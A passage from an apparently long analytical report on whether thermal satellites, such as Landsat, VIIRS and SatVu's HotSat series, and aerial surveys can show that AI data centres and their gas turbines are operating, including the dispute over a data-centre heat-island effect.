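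Warm water discharged into a lake or the sea is the best target for the longwave sensors, because it spreads out until it fills whole pixels. Water also has a steady emissivity, unlike a mixture of metal, gravel and roofing. NASA's *ECOSTRESS Version 3 Level 2 Data Products Released* (2026) describes a new sea surface temperature layer, which makes it simpler to search for warm discharges. But the cooling equipment common at AI sites releases heat to the air, so few of these sites are likely to produce a warm-water plume.

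### Results from flares and factories

No one appears to have published a test of a public thermal satellite on a row of turbines at a compute site. The calculations above are therefore predictions, and the closest evidence comes from other hot industrial targets.

Gas flares have the longest satellite record. *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* explains how the Nightfire program finds them in VIIRS images. In the near-infrared and shortwave bands, the program flags any pixel that exceeds the average by four standard deviations. A separate test plots two mid-wave bands, at 3.7 and 4.05 micrometres, against each other. Pixels of ordinary land, water and cloud lie close to a line, and pixels containing something hot lie away from it. In a pair of images from 21 September 2014, even small flares were detectable at night, but none were detectable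 by day.

Turbine stacks are much harder to detect than flares. At 1.6 micrometres, a square metre of flare at 1,800 K emits about 700 times as much as a square metre of metal at 500 °C. The stack's temperature is also close to that of burning vegetation, which is roughly half that of a flare. The older flare maps excluded such fires by discarding every site with an average temperature below 1,300 K, which would have excluded turbines too. The 2023 catalogue dropped that rule and relied more on whether the heat persisted in one place, which helps distinguish factories from wildfires.

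The catalogue uses data from 2012 to 2022, before xAI brought its first turbines to Memphis, so a recent plant's absence from it proves nothing. An analyst could look up the nightly data for the site instead. However, VIIRS's 750 m pixels cover more than four times as much ground at the edge of the image as at the centre, so the same stacks would produce less than a quarter of the signal there. An analyst who ignored this could mistake a change of viewing angle for a plant shutting down.

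SDGSAT-1 provides a closer precedent because its thermal pixels are 30 m wide, small enough for a single 500 °C stack to add about 9 K to a pixel's reading. *The Potential of Using SDGSAT-1 TIS Data to Identify Industrial Heat Sources* (2024) used nine of the satellite's night scenes to search the region around Beijing and Tianjin. The researchers trained a classifier on seven thermal features and three optical ones from Landsat, then checked its detections against Google Earth. They found at least twice as many industrial heat sources as two earlier VIIRS-based inventories. The new ones included 53 thermal power plants.

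Power plants were the coolest of the six types of site in the study. Their production areas averaged 277 K (about 4 °C), while those of cement plants reached 302 K (about 29 °C). Individual turbine stacks might be easier to detect than that average suggests, because a simple-cycle turbine has much hotter exhaust than a plant with a boiler. The study was designed to find industrial areas, partly from daytime images of their buildings. Finding a power plant this way is easier than showing which of its units are running.

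### Telling whether a power plant is on

In *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (2020), Couture, O'Connor and colleagues trained models to classify a coal plant as on or off from a single Sentinel-2 or Landsat 8 image. They used plants above 500 MW in the United States, Europe and Australia, and checked the results against generation records. Of these plants, 127 had cooling towers and 36 had once-through cooling, which takes in water from a river or sea and returns it warm. They tested each model only on plants that were not in its training data.

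Plants were on in 82% of the images, so a model that always predicted "on" would have been right most of the time. The team therefore used a score that weights both states equally, with about 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. For plants with cooling towers, the best model scored 0.81 with Sentinel-2 and 0.76 with Landsat 8. For plants with once-through cooling, all the models scored between 0.57 and 0.63.

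Landsat's thermal bands seem to have contributed little. Sentinel-2 has none, yet it gave the better result for cooling towers, which Couture and colleagues attribute to its smaller pixels. At once-through plants, where warm water and a thin smoke plume were the only signs of operation, the models did little better than guessing even with Landsat's thermal data. This is weaker evidence against the thermal bands than it seems, because the team had about 3.5 times fewer images of such plants and did not test the thermal bands separately.

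The models mostly recognised the white vapour above the cooling towers. They often misclassified running plants as idle on hot or dry days, when the vapour was invisible. The 2024 follow-up, *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, also relies on plumes to estimate how much electricity a plant generates.

This method does not work for a simple-cycle turbine, which has no steam to condense and so no cooling tower. A data centre's own cooling towers may produce vapour, but they do so whether the electricity comes from turbines or the grid. The poor results without a visible plume are still a useful warning, because these coal plants were larger than most on-site gas plants and the researchers had thousands of labelled images.

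### Reactors and warm water

Nuclear plants are among the largest heat sources on the ground, so they show up clearly in published images. AIRCAS (2024), the Chinese institute that built SDGSAT-1's image collection, released a night thermal image of a nuclear plant in Arizona. *Analysis on temperature field in the coastal area of a nuclear power plant* used Landsat 8 and 9 to map sea temperatures off a plant in Fujian, China, in different seasons. The location and purpose of both plants were already publicly known.

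In 2006 Ahn and colleagues used Landsat and NOAA weather satellites to follow warm water from Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outfall, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The plant's capacity is about 5,900 MW, so at the one-third efficiency typical of reactors, it would release about 12,000 MW of heat into the sea at full power, all from one place at the surface.

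Teague and colleagues asked whether a submerged data centre of 150 to 200 MW would leave a similar trace, and their arithmetic also works for a site on land that discharges warm water. The temperature rise equals the heat released divided by the volume of water that flows past each second and the heat capacity of that water:

rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth)

If a data centre released 200 MW of heat into a stream of seawater 100 m wide and 10 m deep, a current of only 0.17 m/s would limit the warming to 0.3 °C. Sea surface temperature varies naturally by at least that much, so an analyst could not attribute the warming to the data centre. In a calm lake, where water 300 m wide and 35 m deep drifts at 0.005 m/s, 150 MW would cause more warming, about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C if only the top 10 m mixed.

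Warm water discharged at the surface would be easier to detect than warm water discharged at the seabed, because the satellites measure temperature at the water's surface. Landsat or ECOSTRESS might therefore find a large water-cooled data centre on a lake or a slow river. The plume would indicate the computing load but provide no evidence about turbines, whose waste heat goes up the stack.

### The QTS Atlanta image

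Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used thermal data collected by Landsat 8 between January and June 2022 to image a data centre, QTS Atlanta 1. The building appeared visibly warmer than its surroundings, and the researchers interpreted this as excess heat from the facility. Friedland and Holloway, of the same group, disclose that QTS now helps fund the group's work on energy uses of satellite data.

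The image shows that the site looked warm from orbit, but not why. Landsat takes its routine images in mid-morning, when a large roof can be warmer than its surroundings without any computers under it. A very large roof also fills whole 100 m pixels, while smaller buildings nearby share theirs with streets and vegetation. Differences in emissivity between roofing materials could increase or reduce the contrast.

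To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the data centre with unheated warehouses that have similar roofs, and preferably with images of the site from before it opened. Night images would remove the direct effect of the sun. Power records would help more, because roofing could not easily explain a signal that rose and fell with the load. The group planned to follow several data centres over time, which would provide some of this evidence.

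A test on turbines could use the same approach. xAI's first Memphis site is a good candidate because it has moved from turbines to a grid connection. If VIIRS can detect the stacks at all, its night readings should have fallen when the turbines shut down. The archive already covers the periods before and after the change.

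## Do data centres warm the ground enough for satellites to measure?

The Wisconsin group's image of QTS Atlanta could not show whether the heat came from the roof itself or from the computers. In 2026 two research teams faced the same problem and came to opposite conclusions. One reported that the ground at thousands of data centres warmed by about 2 °C when the centres opened. The other followed 12 data centres near Tokyo and found almost no warming from the computers.

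Both teams were studying local climate, but the answer also matters for detecting active sites. If running computers warmed the ground for kilometres around, free satellite data would show when a site had started up.

### The claim of a 2 °C rise

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) used land surface temperatures from the MODIS satellite instrument for 2004 to 2024. Land surface temperature is the temperature of the ground, roof or treetop, calculated from the radiation that reaches the satellite. The data were on a 500 m grid, finer than the instrument's 1 km pixels. The team started with more than 11,000 data-centre locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to avoid confusion with heat from factories, traffic and homes. After they discarded outliers and faulty readings, 6,733 data points remained.

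For each site they compared the opening month with the months before it:

rise = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) ÷ k

T₀ is the site's average surface temperature in the month the data centre began operating. The other terms are the averages for the k months before. The team removed the seasonal cycle first, so that a summer opening would not look like warming.

With a five-year baseline (k = 60), the average rise was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. A similar calculation for rings around each site gave a rise of 1 °C as far out as 4.5 km. The effect fell to 30% of its full strength within 7 km and reached out to 10 km. The team counted up to 343 million people living within that distance.

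Marinoni and colleagues assume that heat from the computers causes the rise, and most of their remedies would make computing use less energy. Press coverage took the same view, and Fortune (2026) said that AI infrastructure was significantly warming the areas around it. The paper calls the sites "AI hyperscalers", but most are smaller and older than that suggests. Judge (2026), an analyst at Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, writes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most are 10 to 20 MW and that they predate the AI boom.

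### Construction or computing?

The formula compares each site only with its own past. A study with control sites would also measure similar places that got no data centre, and subtract:

effect = change at the data centre − change at the control site

The subtraction removes anything that affected both places, such as a drought or a warming climate. Climate warming probably contributed little to the rise. When Marinoni and colleagues lengthened the baseline from one year to ten, the average rise grew only from 2.03 to 2.12 °C. That fits a background trend of about 0.02 °C a year, which is far too slow to produce a 2 °C rise.

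New construction is a bigger problem, and a control field would not solve it. A data centre replaces grass or crops with roofs and paving while the field stays as it was, so subtracting the field's readings leaves the effects of the building and the computers mixed together. As at QTS Atlanta, researchers need warehouses as controls, or readings taken after the data centre is finished but before it starts running. Leaving out city sites probably made the two effects harder to separate, because a new building outside a city is more likely to replace vegetation. Plants cool themselves by evaporating water, and by day they are generally cooler than the air, as *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* notes.

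Andy Masley, a blogger who wrote a long critique of the paper, calculated how much construction would produce this warming. One cell of the 500 m grid covers 250,000 m². If roofs and paving are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day, replacing 25,000 m² of grass with them raises the cell's average by 2 °C, and replacing 112,500 m² raises it by 9 °C. Both areas are ordinary for a data-centre campus. Nearby roads, warehouses and housing could produce the weaker warming further out, since developers tend to build data centres where other development is under way.

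The timing of the rise is harder to explain, and Masley says it puzzles him. Roofs and paving go in before opening, so part of the one-year baseline should already include any warming from them, which would make the rise look smaller. Yet the one-year and ten-year baselines give nearly the same result. Heat from the computers fits the data no better. Operators fill their halls over months or years, so the ground should keep warming after a site opens, but the average line is flat within about a month. Large sites should also warm the ground much more than small ones, but most of the values lie between 1.5 and 2.4 °C.

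Masley doubts the opening dates, which came from a database he could not check. But random errors in the dates would blur a jump in temperature. The dates could create one only if the database consistently recorded something like the completion of paving as the start of operations.

### Is there enough heat?

A data centre cannot give the ground more heat than it releases, which limits how far the warming could extend. Masley assumes that an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses at least 10 watts per square metre for every degree it warms. To keep the ground 1.5 °C warmer within 1.6 km of a site, an area of about 8 km², the data centre would have to supply 15 watts per square metre, or about 120 MW. A 100 MW data centre could not do that even if all its heat went into the ground.

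The table extends his method to the distances that Marinoni and colleagues reported. It applies the temperature rise at the edge of each circle to the whole circle, which understates the heat needed because the centre should be warmer.

| Radius | Rise at the edge | Heat needed | Multiple of a 15 MW site's heat | Multiple of a 100 MW site's heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km | 1.5 °C | 120 MW | 8 | 1.2 |
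| 4.5 km | 1.0 °C | 640 MW | 42 | 6 |
| 7 km | 0.6 °C | 950 MW | 64 | 10 |

Most of the heat never reaches the ground, because warm air rises and blows away. Masley guesses that 2 to 5% of it warms the surface within 1.6 km, which for a 100 MW site would raise the surface temperature by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. That percentage is the weakest number in his argument, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because the shortfalls in the table are calculated as if no heat escaped.

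Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that data centres could help explain unusual warming across whole regions, including about 2 °C in Aragón, Spain. Aragón covers roughly 47,700 km², so warming all of it by 2 °C would take about 950 GW at Masley's rate of heat loss. A region that warmed evenly would lose heat more slowly than a small patch does, but even at a tenth of that rate, the data centres would need to release about 95 GW.

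The argument is weaker for the largest AI sites. A 1 GW site releases ten times as much heat as Masley's example, so the same percentages give a rise of 0.2 to 0.5 °C within 1.6 km. Simple-cycle turbines at 36% efficiency would add 1.8 GW of heat, although their hot exhaust rises quickly from tall stacks and probably warms the ground much less per megawatt. Neither of the 2026 satellite studies tested a gigawatt site with its own turbines.

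### Twelve data centres near Tokyo

In November 2026 Jiawei Jing and colleagues published a study in *Environmental Research Letters* that used control sites. They used 13 years of thermal satellite images to follow 12 data centres, dating from 2011 to 2025, in Japan's largest data-centre hub, and examined day and night separately. Harper (2026) summarises the results for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*.

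The ground at the sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler during the day after a data centre opened. The team attributes this to modern roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the cropland and open fields they replaced. At night, when heat from the computers should be easiest to notice, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed. Night warming across the whole cluster, which is several kilometres wide, stayed below 0.3 °C. The team also calculated that the regional warming in the earlier paper would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release.

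The most direct tests of whether construction or computing causes the warming come from dry and continental climates. Sites there became warmer at night during construction, before anyone had installed or switched on the servers. Ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses showed the same pattern.

The Tokyo result also counts against part of the critics' case. Masley and Judge both argue that hot roofs and car parks are enough to explain the 2 °C rise, but new buildings near Tokyo made the ground cooler by day. Masley withdrew his suggestion that roofs explain the timing after architects told him that roofs are often cooler than a construction site. The effect of a new building seems to depend on its materials and on what stood there before. Replacing dark bare soil with a white roof could cool a site, while replacing irrigated crops with asphalt would warm it.

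Jing's study is better evidence of the computers' own effect on ground temperature, because its controls and night readings address the main weakness of the earlier study. But it is much smaller, and its main sample comes from one humid region. Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, and Judge's employer serves the data-centre industry, so neither critic is disinterested. Marinoni's team does not appear to have replied publicly.

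Some of the changes satellites record at a new building may not be real. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (Zhan, Bechtel and colleagues, 2025) reports that many temperature products use emissivity values suited to natural surfaces, and that errors over cities can reach 3 to 5 °C or more. Suppose the software assumes an emissivity of 0.95 but a new roof has 0.90. Under the clear sky from the earlier duct example, a roof at 17 °C would look about 2 °C too cold, an error as large as the effects in dispute.

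This error would appear when builders installed the roof, and it could hide some of the computers' heat if researchers compared the site with the original field. It would largely cancel if they compared the finished, idle building with the same building in operation, provided the roof stayed clean and the satellite viewed it from a similar angle.

### Warm air in Phoenix

Researchers at Arizona State University measured the air instead of the ground. From June to October 2025 they drove cars with fast-response thermometers around four data centres in the Phoenix area, taking upwind and downwind measurements at the same time. The sites ranged from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that the downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and as much as 2.2 °C warmer at times. The team could detect the difference up to about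 500 m from a site's boundary.

The upwind readings act as a control because they share the same weather and time of day as the downwind readings. Buildings and car parks also warm the passing air, so the measurements do not completely isolate the computers' heat. But the data centres' cooling equipment was blowing out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings, which makes it the most likely main source. David Sailor, who led the work, told the Arizona Daily Star that a large data centre can release up to 6,000 watts per square metre, compared with about 1,000 from the sun.

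These measurements are compatible with the Tokyo study, which allows for air warming of less than 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents in dry climates. The previous section's formula for warm water also works for air, with wind speed in place of current speed, and it shows why the effect is so local.

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kJ. If 100 MW of heat enters a stream of air 400 m wide and 100 m deep, moving at 2.5 m per second, the air warms by about 0.8 °C. If the same heat spreads over a stream 3.2 km wide, the rise is only 0.1 °C, and deeper mixing would reduce it further. These dimensions are illustrative, but a data centre could plausibly warm the next few streets without warming the whole district.

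A thermal satellite would still miss most of this, because it can detect the warm air only after the air has warmed the ground. Air and ground temperatures are only loosely linked by day, when sunlight heats surfaces directly while the air keeps mixing with cooler air from elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues point out that some surfaces in sunshine are 20 to 30 °C hotter than the air, and a city's pattern of hot and cool places can differ completely between surface and air.

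At night the ground is usually slightly colder than the air, and their temperatures follow each other more closely than during the day. Night images are therefore better for detecting the Phoenix effect, but the signal would be under 1 °C on a typical night and would move with the wind. A monthly average would spread it around the site.

### Averages and equipment

Average surface temperature is therefore a poor indicator of whether a data centre is running. An analyst who took warming as evidence of operation could mistake a finished but empty building for a working one. Near Tokyo, the ground became cooler by day at sites that were running, so the same analyst would have mistaken working sites for idle ones. Night warming can show that construction has begun, but an ordinary photograph shows this more clearly.

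The weak results come partly from averaging over large areas, so they do not rule out detecting the equipment itself. The fan deck for a 100 MW load, about 4,200 m² in the earlier example, fills less than 2% of a 500 m grid cell. If the deck is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, it raises the cell's average by about 0.17 °C, within the 0.3 °C limit that Jing's team found for the cluster. One 3 m stack opening at 500 °C would add about 0.04 °C to the average in the longwave band. In an image with 3.5 m pixels, the fan deck would fill hundreds of pixels and keep its full contrast in each.

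## What do commercial thermal satellites add?

SatVu, a London company, sells thermal satellite images with 3.5 m pixels. An analyst can use them to distinguish a hot stack from the gravel beside it, which no public satellite allows. SatVu also tells investors that its images show when a data centre starts operating and how hard it is running. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because SatVu or its partners published nearly all of it and most of it concerns refineries and gas-export plants.

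### What a 3.5 m pixel can separate

One 100 m Landsat pixel covers as much ground as 816 SatVu pixels. The National (2026) calls SatVu's cameras 30 times more powerful than Landsat's, which is about the ratio of the pixel widths.

Commercial thermal satellites help most with turbine stacks. Two stacks 10 m apart are almost three pixels apart in the image, so each can appear as its own hot spot. Chillers are harder to tell apart because one the size of a shipping container, about 12 m by 2.4 m, covers only a little over two pixels, and a row of them a metre or two apart merges into one warm strip. An analyst could tell that the row is warm, and perhaps that one end is cold, but could not reliably count the units.

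Those figures apply when the satellite points straight down. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the pixels of SatVu's first satellite grew to 6.8 m at its widest viewing angle, 45°. A pixel that wide covers 46 m², so the 3 m stack opening from the earlier example fills 15% of it instead of 58%. The pixel's mid-wave brightness temperature drops from about 420 °C to about 290 °C. Stacks 10 m apart start to blur together, and only the top 3 m or so of the stack's inside wall, the coolest part, is visible.

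The smaller pixels are also noisier. ESA lists a sensitivity of 2 K, compared with 0.07 K for Landsat 9. Noise of 2 K doesn't matter for a stack at several hundred degrees, but it is a fifth of the temperature difference when a fan deck is 10 K warmer than its surroundings. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes a "stacked" file that combines several frames from one pass. Averaging 16 frames, for example, would cut random noise to a quarter, or 0.5 K.

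At night the sensor uses the whole band from 3.7 to 5 micrometres. By day a filter narrows it to 4.5 to 5 micrometres, where sunlight is weaker and the ground's own emission is stronger. At 4.7 micrometres, sunlit ground with 10% reflectance reflects about 0.12 units of radiance and emits about 1.35, whereas at 3.8 micrometres the two were nearly equal. A fan deck 10 K warmer than its surroundings adds 0.57 units, much more than a slightly paler roof would. Daytime images are therefore more useful for observing cooling equipment than the earlier calculation at 3.8 micrometres suggested.

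The filter cannot remove the heat that roofs and roads have stored from the sun. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes a night image in which Riyadh's road network still glows.

SatVu's band also includes wavelengths just above 4.3 micrometres. Hot carbon dioxide emits over a slightly wider range around 4.3 micrometres than cool air absorbs, so the sensor may detect a little radiation from the exhaust gas as well as from the stack. No one appears to have measured how much.

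### HotSat-1, HotSat-2 and HotSat-3

SatVu launched HotSat-1 in June 2023 with a mid-wave camera from the Italian company Leonardo. The satellite crossed the equator shortly after midnight and shortly after midday, and the midnight pass is better for observing cooling equipment than Landsat's 10 p.m. pass. Each scene measured about 3.5 by 4.5 km, or 16 km², and the satellite could take 200 a day. At that rate, covering Texas once would take about seven months, even with no cloud and no other customers. HotSat is therefore useful for examining a known site but poorly suited to searching for new ones.

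HotSat-1's thermal camera failed in December 2023, after six months. ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*, which offered the archive to researchers, lists only 438 images. SatVu collected £10 million in insurance and took advance orders worth millions of dollars for its next satellite, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026).

HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March 2026 (SatVu, 2026). The company released the satellite's first images on 7 May, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on 29 June. In May, HotSat-3 was due to launch "by the end of the year", according to SpaceNews' *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia*. Its first images were out by 7 December, when SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as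 Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) appeared. Two more satellites are in production, and SatVu wants at least ten by the end of 2029, which would allow up to 20 passes a day over one place.

xAI brought its first turbines to Memphis in 2024 and Vantage's Virginia plant started in September 2025, both during the gap between the first two HotSat satellites. HotSat therefore has no images of either site from the months around start-up, so an analyst cannot use it to compare the plants before and after.

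### A cryptocurrency mine in Texas

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Like an AI data centre, a bitcoin mine consists of halls full of computers. SatVu did not name the owner, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) notes that the Riot Platforms mine, the largest in the country, is in Rockdale and uses 700 MW.

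Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear separately in the image, some warm and some not. SatVu infers that the warm parts were running under load and that the cold ones were dormant, but it published no power records or operator statement to confirm this. The inference is plausible for the chillers, but a cold section could be unfinished, broken or switched off for a few hours. Bitcoin miners in Texas often shut down when electricity is expensive. HotSat-1 took the image, so it was about two years old when SatVu released it.

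A mid-wave camera records the outer surface of a building's roof and the equipment on and around the building. It cannot see through the roof, so any claim about the interior is an inference, including the description in SatVu's announcement of activity "inside" the data centre.

### A refinery in Cuba

HotSat-2 imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April 2026 and recorded heat from its equipment. Two days later the Cuban government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents the image as evidence that the refinery was running before anyone acknowledged it.

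This example has the best outside support of SatVu's first three examples, because the government's announcement did not depend on the satellite. A refinery with products to announce on 27 April was very probably processing oil on the 25th. But SatVu published the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so it was not a public prediction. SatVu also released no earlier image of the refinery when it was cold, which would have shown that the heat was new.

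A plant can also give off heat while producing nothing. HotSat-1 photographed Kuwait's Al Zour refinery after a fire had shut it down, and the refinery's flare stack was still active two weeks later, according to The National.

### A reactor in North Korea

SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite repeatedly imaged Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear research centre, where outside observers suspected that an experimental light water reactor was close to starting. The National reports that the images showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors. Warm water leaving a reactor is good evidence that something inside is producing heat, and a series of images is more convincing than one because each can be compared with earlier images of the same river.

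SatVu has not published the temperatures or an independent check of the images. The International Atomic Energy Agency said in December 2023 that the same reactor was discharging warm water, which suggested that it had started. But the agency has no inspectors at Yongbyon, so it also relied on remote observation, and it said it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

Few AI sites discharge warm water into a river, so this method has little direct use there. The Yongbyon example is valuable because it includes repeated observations, which the Rockdale and Cuban examples lack.

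### Gas turbines at Golden Pass

The closest published case to a turbine-powered data centre is Golden Pass, a Texas terminal that liquefies natural gas for export. In its liquefaction units, called trains, gas turbines drive the compressors and long rows of fans remove heat. In SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026), the imagery firm AllSource Analysis compares HotSat-2 images of the terminal from 3 May and 9 July 2026.

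On 3 May, Train 1 gave off no discernible heat. On 9 July, AllSource found heat at the turbines' exhaust stacks and along the whole length of the air coolers. It matched these warm spots to a plan of the equipment and concluded that the train was running. The terminal's own power plant gave off less heat, though still a detectable amount, and different turbines were active on the two dates.

This is close to what an analyst would want at an AI site. Hot stacks and warm coolers are separate pieces of evidence, and the cold image from May rules out roofing or paving as the explanation. The result also counts against the claim in SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* that satellite imagery cannot show whether a site is operating. SynMax is a rival that sells thermal drone surveys of data centres.

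AllSource is a separate firm, but SatVu published the analysis to promote its own product. AllSource also used other data, including signs of flaring. The announcement includes no temperatures, detection threshold or operating log. It is unclear how often the method would miss a running turbine whose stack has a bend or silencer.

### Does a warm site mean a working data centre?

SatVu aims its go-live claim at investors who want to know whether a data centre has opened on schedule. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that signs of a data centre starting up are often visible days or weeks before public announcements. SatVu had no working satellite when it published this in January 2026, and its only example was the Rockdale image, a single picture of a mine that was already operating. It does not appear to have published before-and-after images of any data centre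 starting up.

"Going live" is also several events, which warm different equipment at different times. Transformers come first. A transformer loses some power as heat as soon as it is connected, and the rest of its losses grow with the square of the load:

heat = idle loss + full-load loss × (load ÷ rated load)²

As an illustration, a large transformer might lose 50 kW as heat when idle and a further 250 kW at full load. It would give off 50 kW before any server is switched on, 113 kW at half load and 300 kW at full load. A faintly warm transformer therefore shows that the power is connected, which could happen months before the computers arrive.

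Cooling equipment is better evidence, but it also runs before a data center opens. Engineers test a new hall with load banks, big electric heaters that stand in for the servers. The chillers get as warm as they would with real computers, so testing and computing look the same in a thermal image. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that SatVu says it can detect air conditioning switching on, substations starting to emit heat and water cooling coming into use, but all three can happen during a test. Repeated images could help, because a test ends after days or weeks while computing continues.

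Thermal images could be tested fairly at Abilene, Texas. UP42, which resells satellite images, uses a HotSat-2 picture of a data centre there as the sample on its *SatVu* product page. The page doesn't name the site, but it is presumably Stargate Abilene, which has ten gas turbines. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI estimates the site's IT power at 824 MW and tracks its growth using optical images, a model of cooling equipment, company documents and drone pictures. SatVu could compare dated thermal images with that timeline building by building. Comparing them with metered power would be a stronger test, because Epoch AI's figures are estimates.

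### Measuring intensity

SatVu's technology chief, Scott Herman, says that the images confirm "what is running, when, and at what intensity". The company's published results best support the claim about what is running. On intensity, SatVu states in captions that the Jamnagar refinery in India was below full capacity and that Gorgon, an Australian gas-export plant, was running at 50%. It gives no method for either claim and no production data from the plants' owners. Gorgon has three liquefaction trains, so counting the ones that were on would give a third, two-thirds or all of its capacity. SatVu must have used some further estimate to reach 50%.

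The fan deck's temperature still depends on fan speed and weather as well as load, which is a harder problem than sensor noise. The deck for a 100 MW load fills about 340 pixels, so averaging them would reduce random noise from 2 K to about 0.1 K.

Images from different nights can also be hard to compare, because SatVu's standard image contains relative values instead of temperatures, with the coldest pixel in the scene set to zero. If a deck is at 30 °C on two nights, and the coldest pixel is at 15 °C on the first and 5 °C on the second, the deck's value rises from the equivalent of 15 degrees to 25 even though its temperature hasn't changed. Display settings can mislead too. eoPortal reproduces pictures from the camera's test flights in which processing to bring out detail in cold areas left the hot spots saturated.

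An analyst needs brightness temperatures to compare images from different dates. These were available for HotSat-1 only as a prototype for selected scenes, but UP42 lists them as a product for HotSat-2. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a programme that endorses commercial satellites after checking their data intensively, and SatVu (2024) called the release of the HotSat-1 archive a significant step towards approval. No independent test of HotSat-2's temperatures appears to be public.

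### Ordering an image

UP42 prices images in its own credits. A new HotSat image costs at least 113,700 credits, and an archive image costs at least 56,900. The archive starts in 2026. For comparison, SynMax charges $1,000 for a thermal drone visit with expert analysis.

SatVu's terms of sale allow for cloudy images, although the company promises monitoring "regardless of weather". A customer with a standard order can set a limit on cloud cover, but no lower than 25% of the scene. That is about 4 km², enough to hide a whole campus. A high-priority order has no limit, so the buyer may receive an image that shows only cloud.

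The advertised daily revisit also depends on tilting the satellite further, which makes the images less sharp. ESA says HotSat-1 can revisit a site at 40° latitude, roughly that of Philadelphia, every day if it tilts up to 45° and every two days if it stays within 30°. If cloud blocked half of all passes, an analyst who wanted the sharper images would get one about every four days.

In the temperature product, 90% of points lie within 15 m of their true location, but neighbouring turbines are less than 15 m apart. The less processed image can be off by 200 m. The analyst therefore has to line the image up with roads and buildings before deciding which turbine is hot.

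SatVu intends to sell to almost anyone, but not to countries under British trade embargoes, such as Russia. Its customers include the US government, and NATO's innovation fund is an investor. A government that distrusted those ties might not accept a HotSat image as neutral evidence. A government under embargo could not order its own HotSat images to check.

### Other thermal satellites

Other companies' thermal satellites serve mostly farmers, water managers and fire services, and their pixels are much larger. The table uses approximate design figures and assumes the satellites view the 500 °C stack from earlier at night.

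| Satellite | Thermal pixel | Band | Effect of one stack on its pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 m | mid-wave | reads about 420 °C |
| SkyBee-1 (constellr) | 30 m | longwave | 9 K warmer |
| VanZyl-2 (Hydrosat) | 70 m | longwave | 1.8 K warmer |
| FOREST-3 (OroraTech) | 200 m | mid-wave and longwave | 11 K warmer (mid-wave) |

FOREST-3 has the largest pixels of the four but would register a stack more strongly than SkyBee-1 because it has a mid-wave band. This assumes its sensor noise is low enough at ordinary ground temperatures, which it may not be, since OroraTech built the satellite to find fires. SatNow's *OroraTech Launches FOREST-3 Thermal Satellite with SpaceX for Wildfire Detection* describes its product as near-real-time wildfire alerts. Satellites of this type might detect a large turbine plant but could not show which turbines were on. The same applies to the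 four Greek satellites in ESA's *Hellenic Fire System achieves first light* (2026), which launched in May with mid-wave and longwave cameras.

SkyBee-1 has pixels small enough to isolate a large cooling yard, though ESA's *HiVE’s Sky-Bee-1* describes it as a tool for climate, resource and food-security decisions. Hydrosat's VanZyl-2 launched in June 2025 (Oxford, 2025, *Muon Space Expands Earth Imaging Capabilities with Launch of Hydrosat Thermal Mission*) and is used mainly for farming and drought. Its pixels are about as wide as those of NASA's ECOSTRESS, so it provides images on more dates but no finer detail. Access is fairly easy because Hydrosat opened an online portal in July 2026 with images covering 500 million km² (Mittelstand Cafe, 2026, *Hydrosat startet Data-Discovery-Plattform und erschließt damit 500 Millionen Quadratkilometer Satellitenbilder*).

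Albedo, an American company, aimed for finer resolution than SatVu's. In March 2025 it launched Clarity-1 with a longwave camera designed for 2 m pixels, but the company does not appear to sell thermal images of industrial sites.

Hydrosat (2026) announced Osiris, a constellation that would combine sharper thermal images with daily coverage of wide areas. Its Nyktòs programme will develop high-resolution thermal imaging for government surveillance, according to Faleti (2026) in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*. A second supplier at a few metres' resolution would let analysts check SatVu's readings of a site against another company's images.

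## What has thermal imaging from aircraft and drones proved about running turbines?

The best public evidence of running turbines at AI sites comes from aircraft and drones. Since April 2025 environmental lawyers and journalists have flown thermal cameras over or near xAI's two gas plants, in Memphis and Southaven, and counted the hot turbines. Company emails and official statements provide a check on these counts that most of SatVu's examples lack.

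The table lists the main flights. The Vineland rows are for gas generators at a New Jersey data centre. The published accounts do not name the thermal camera models.

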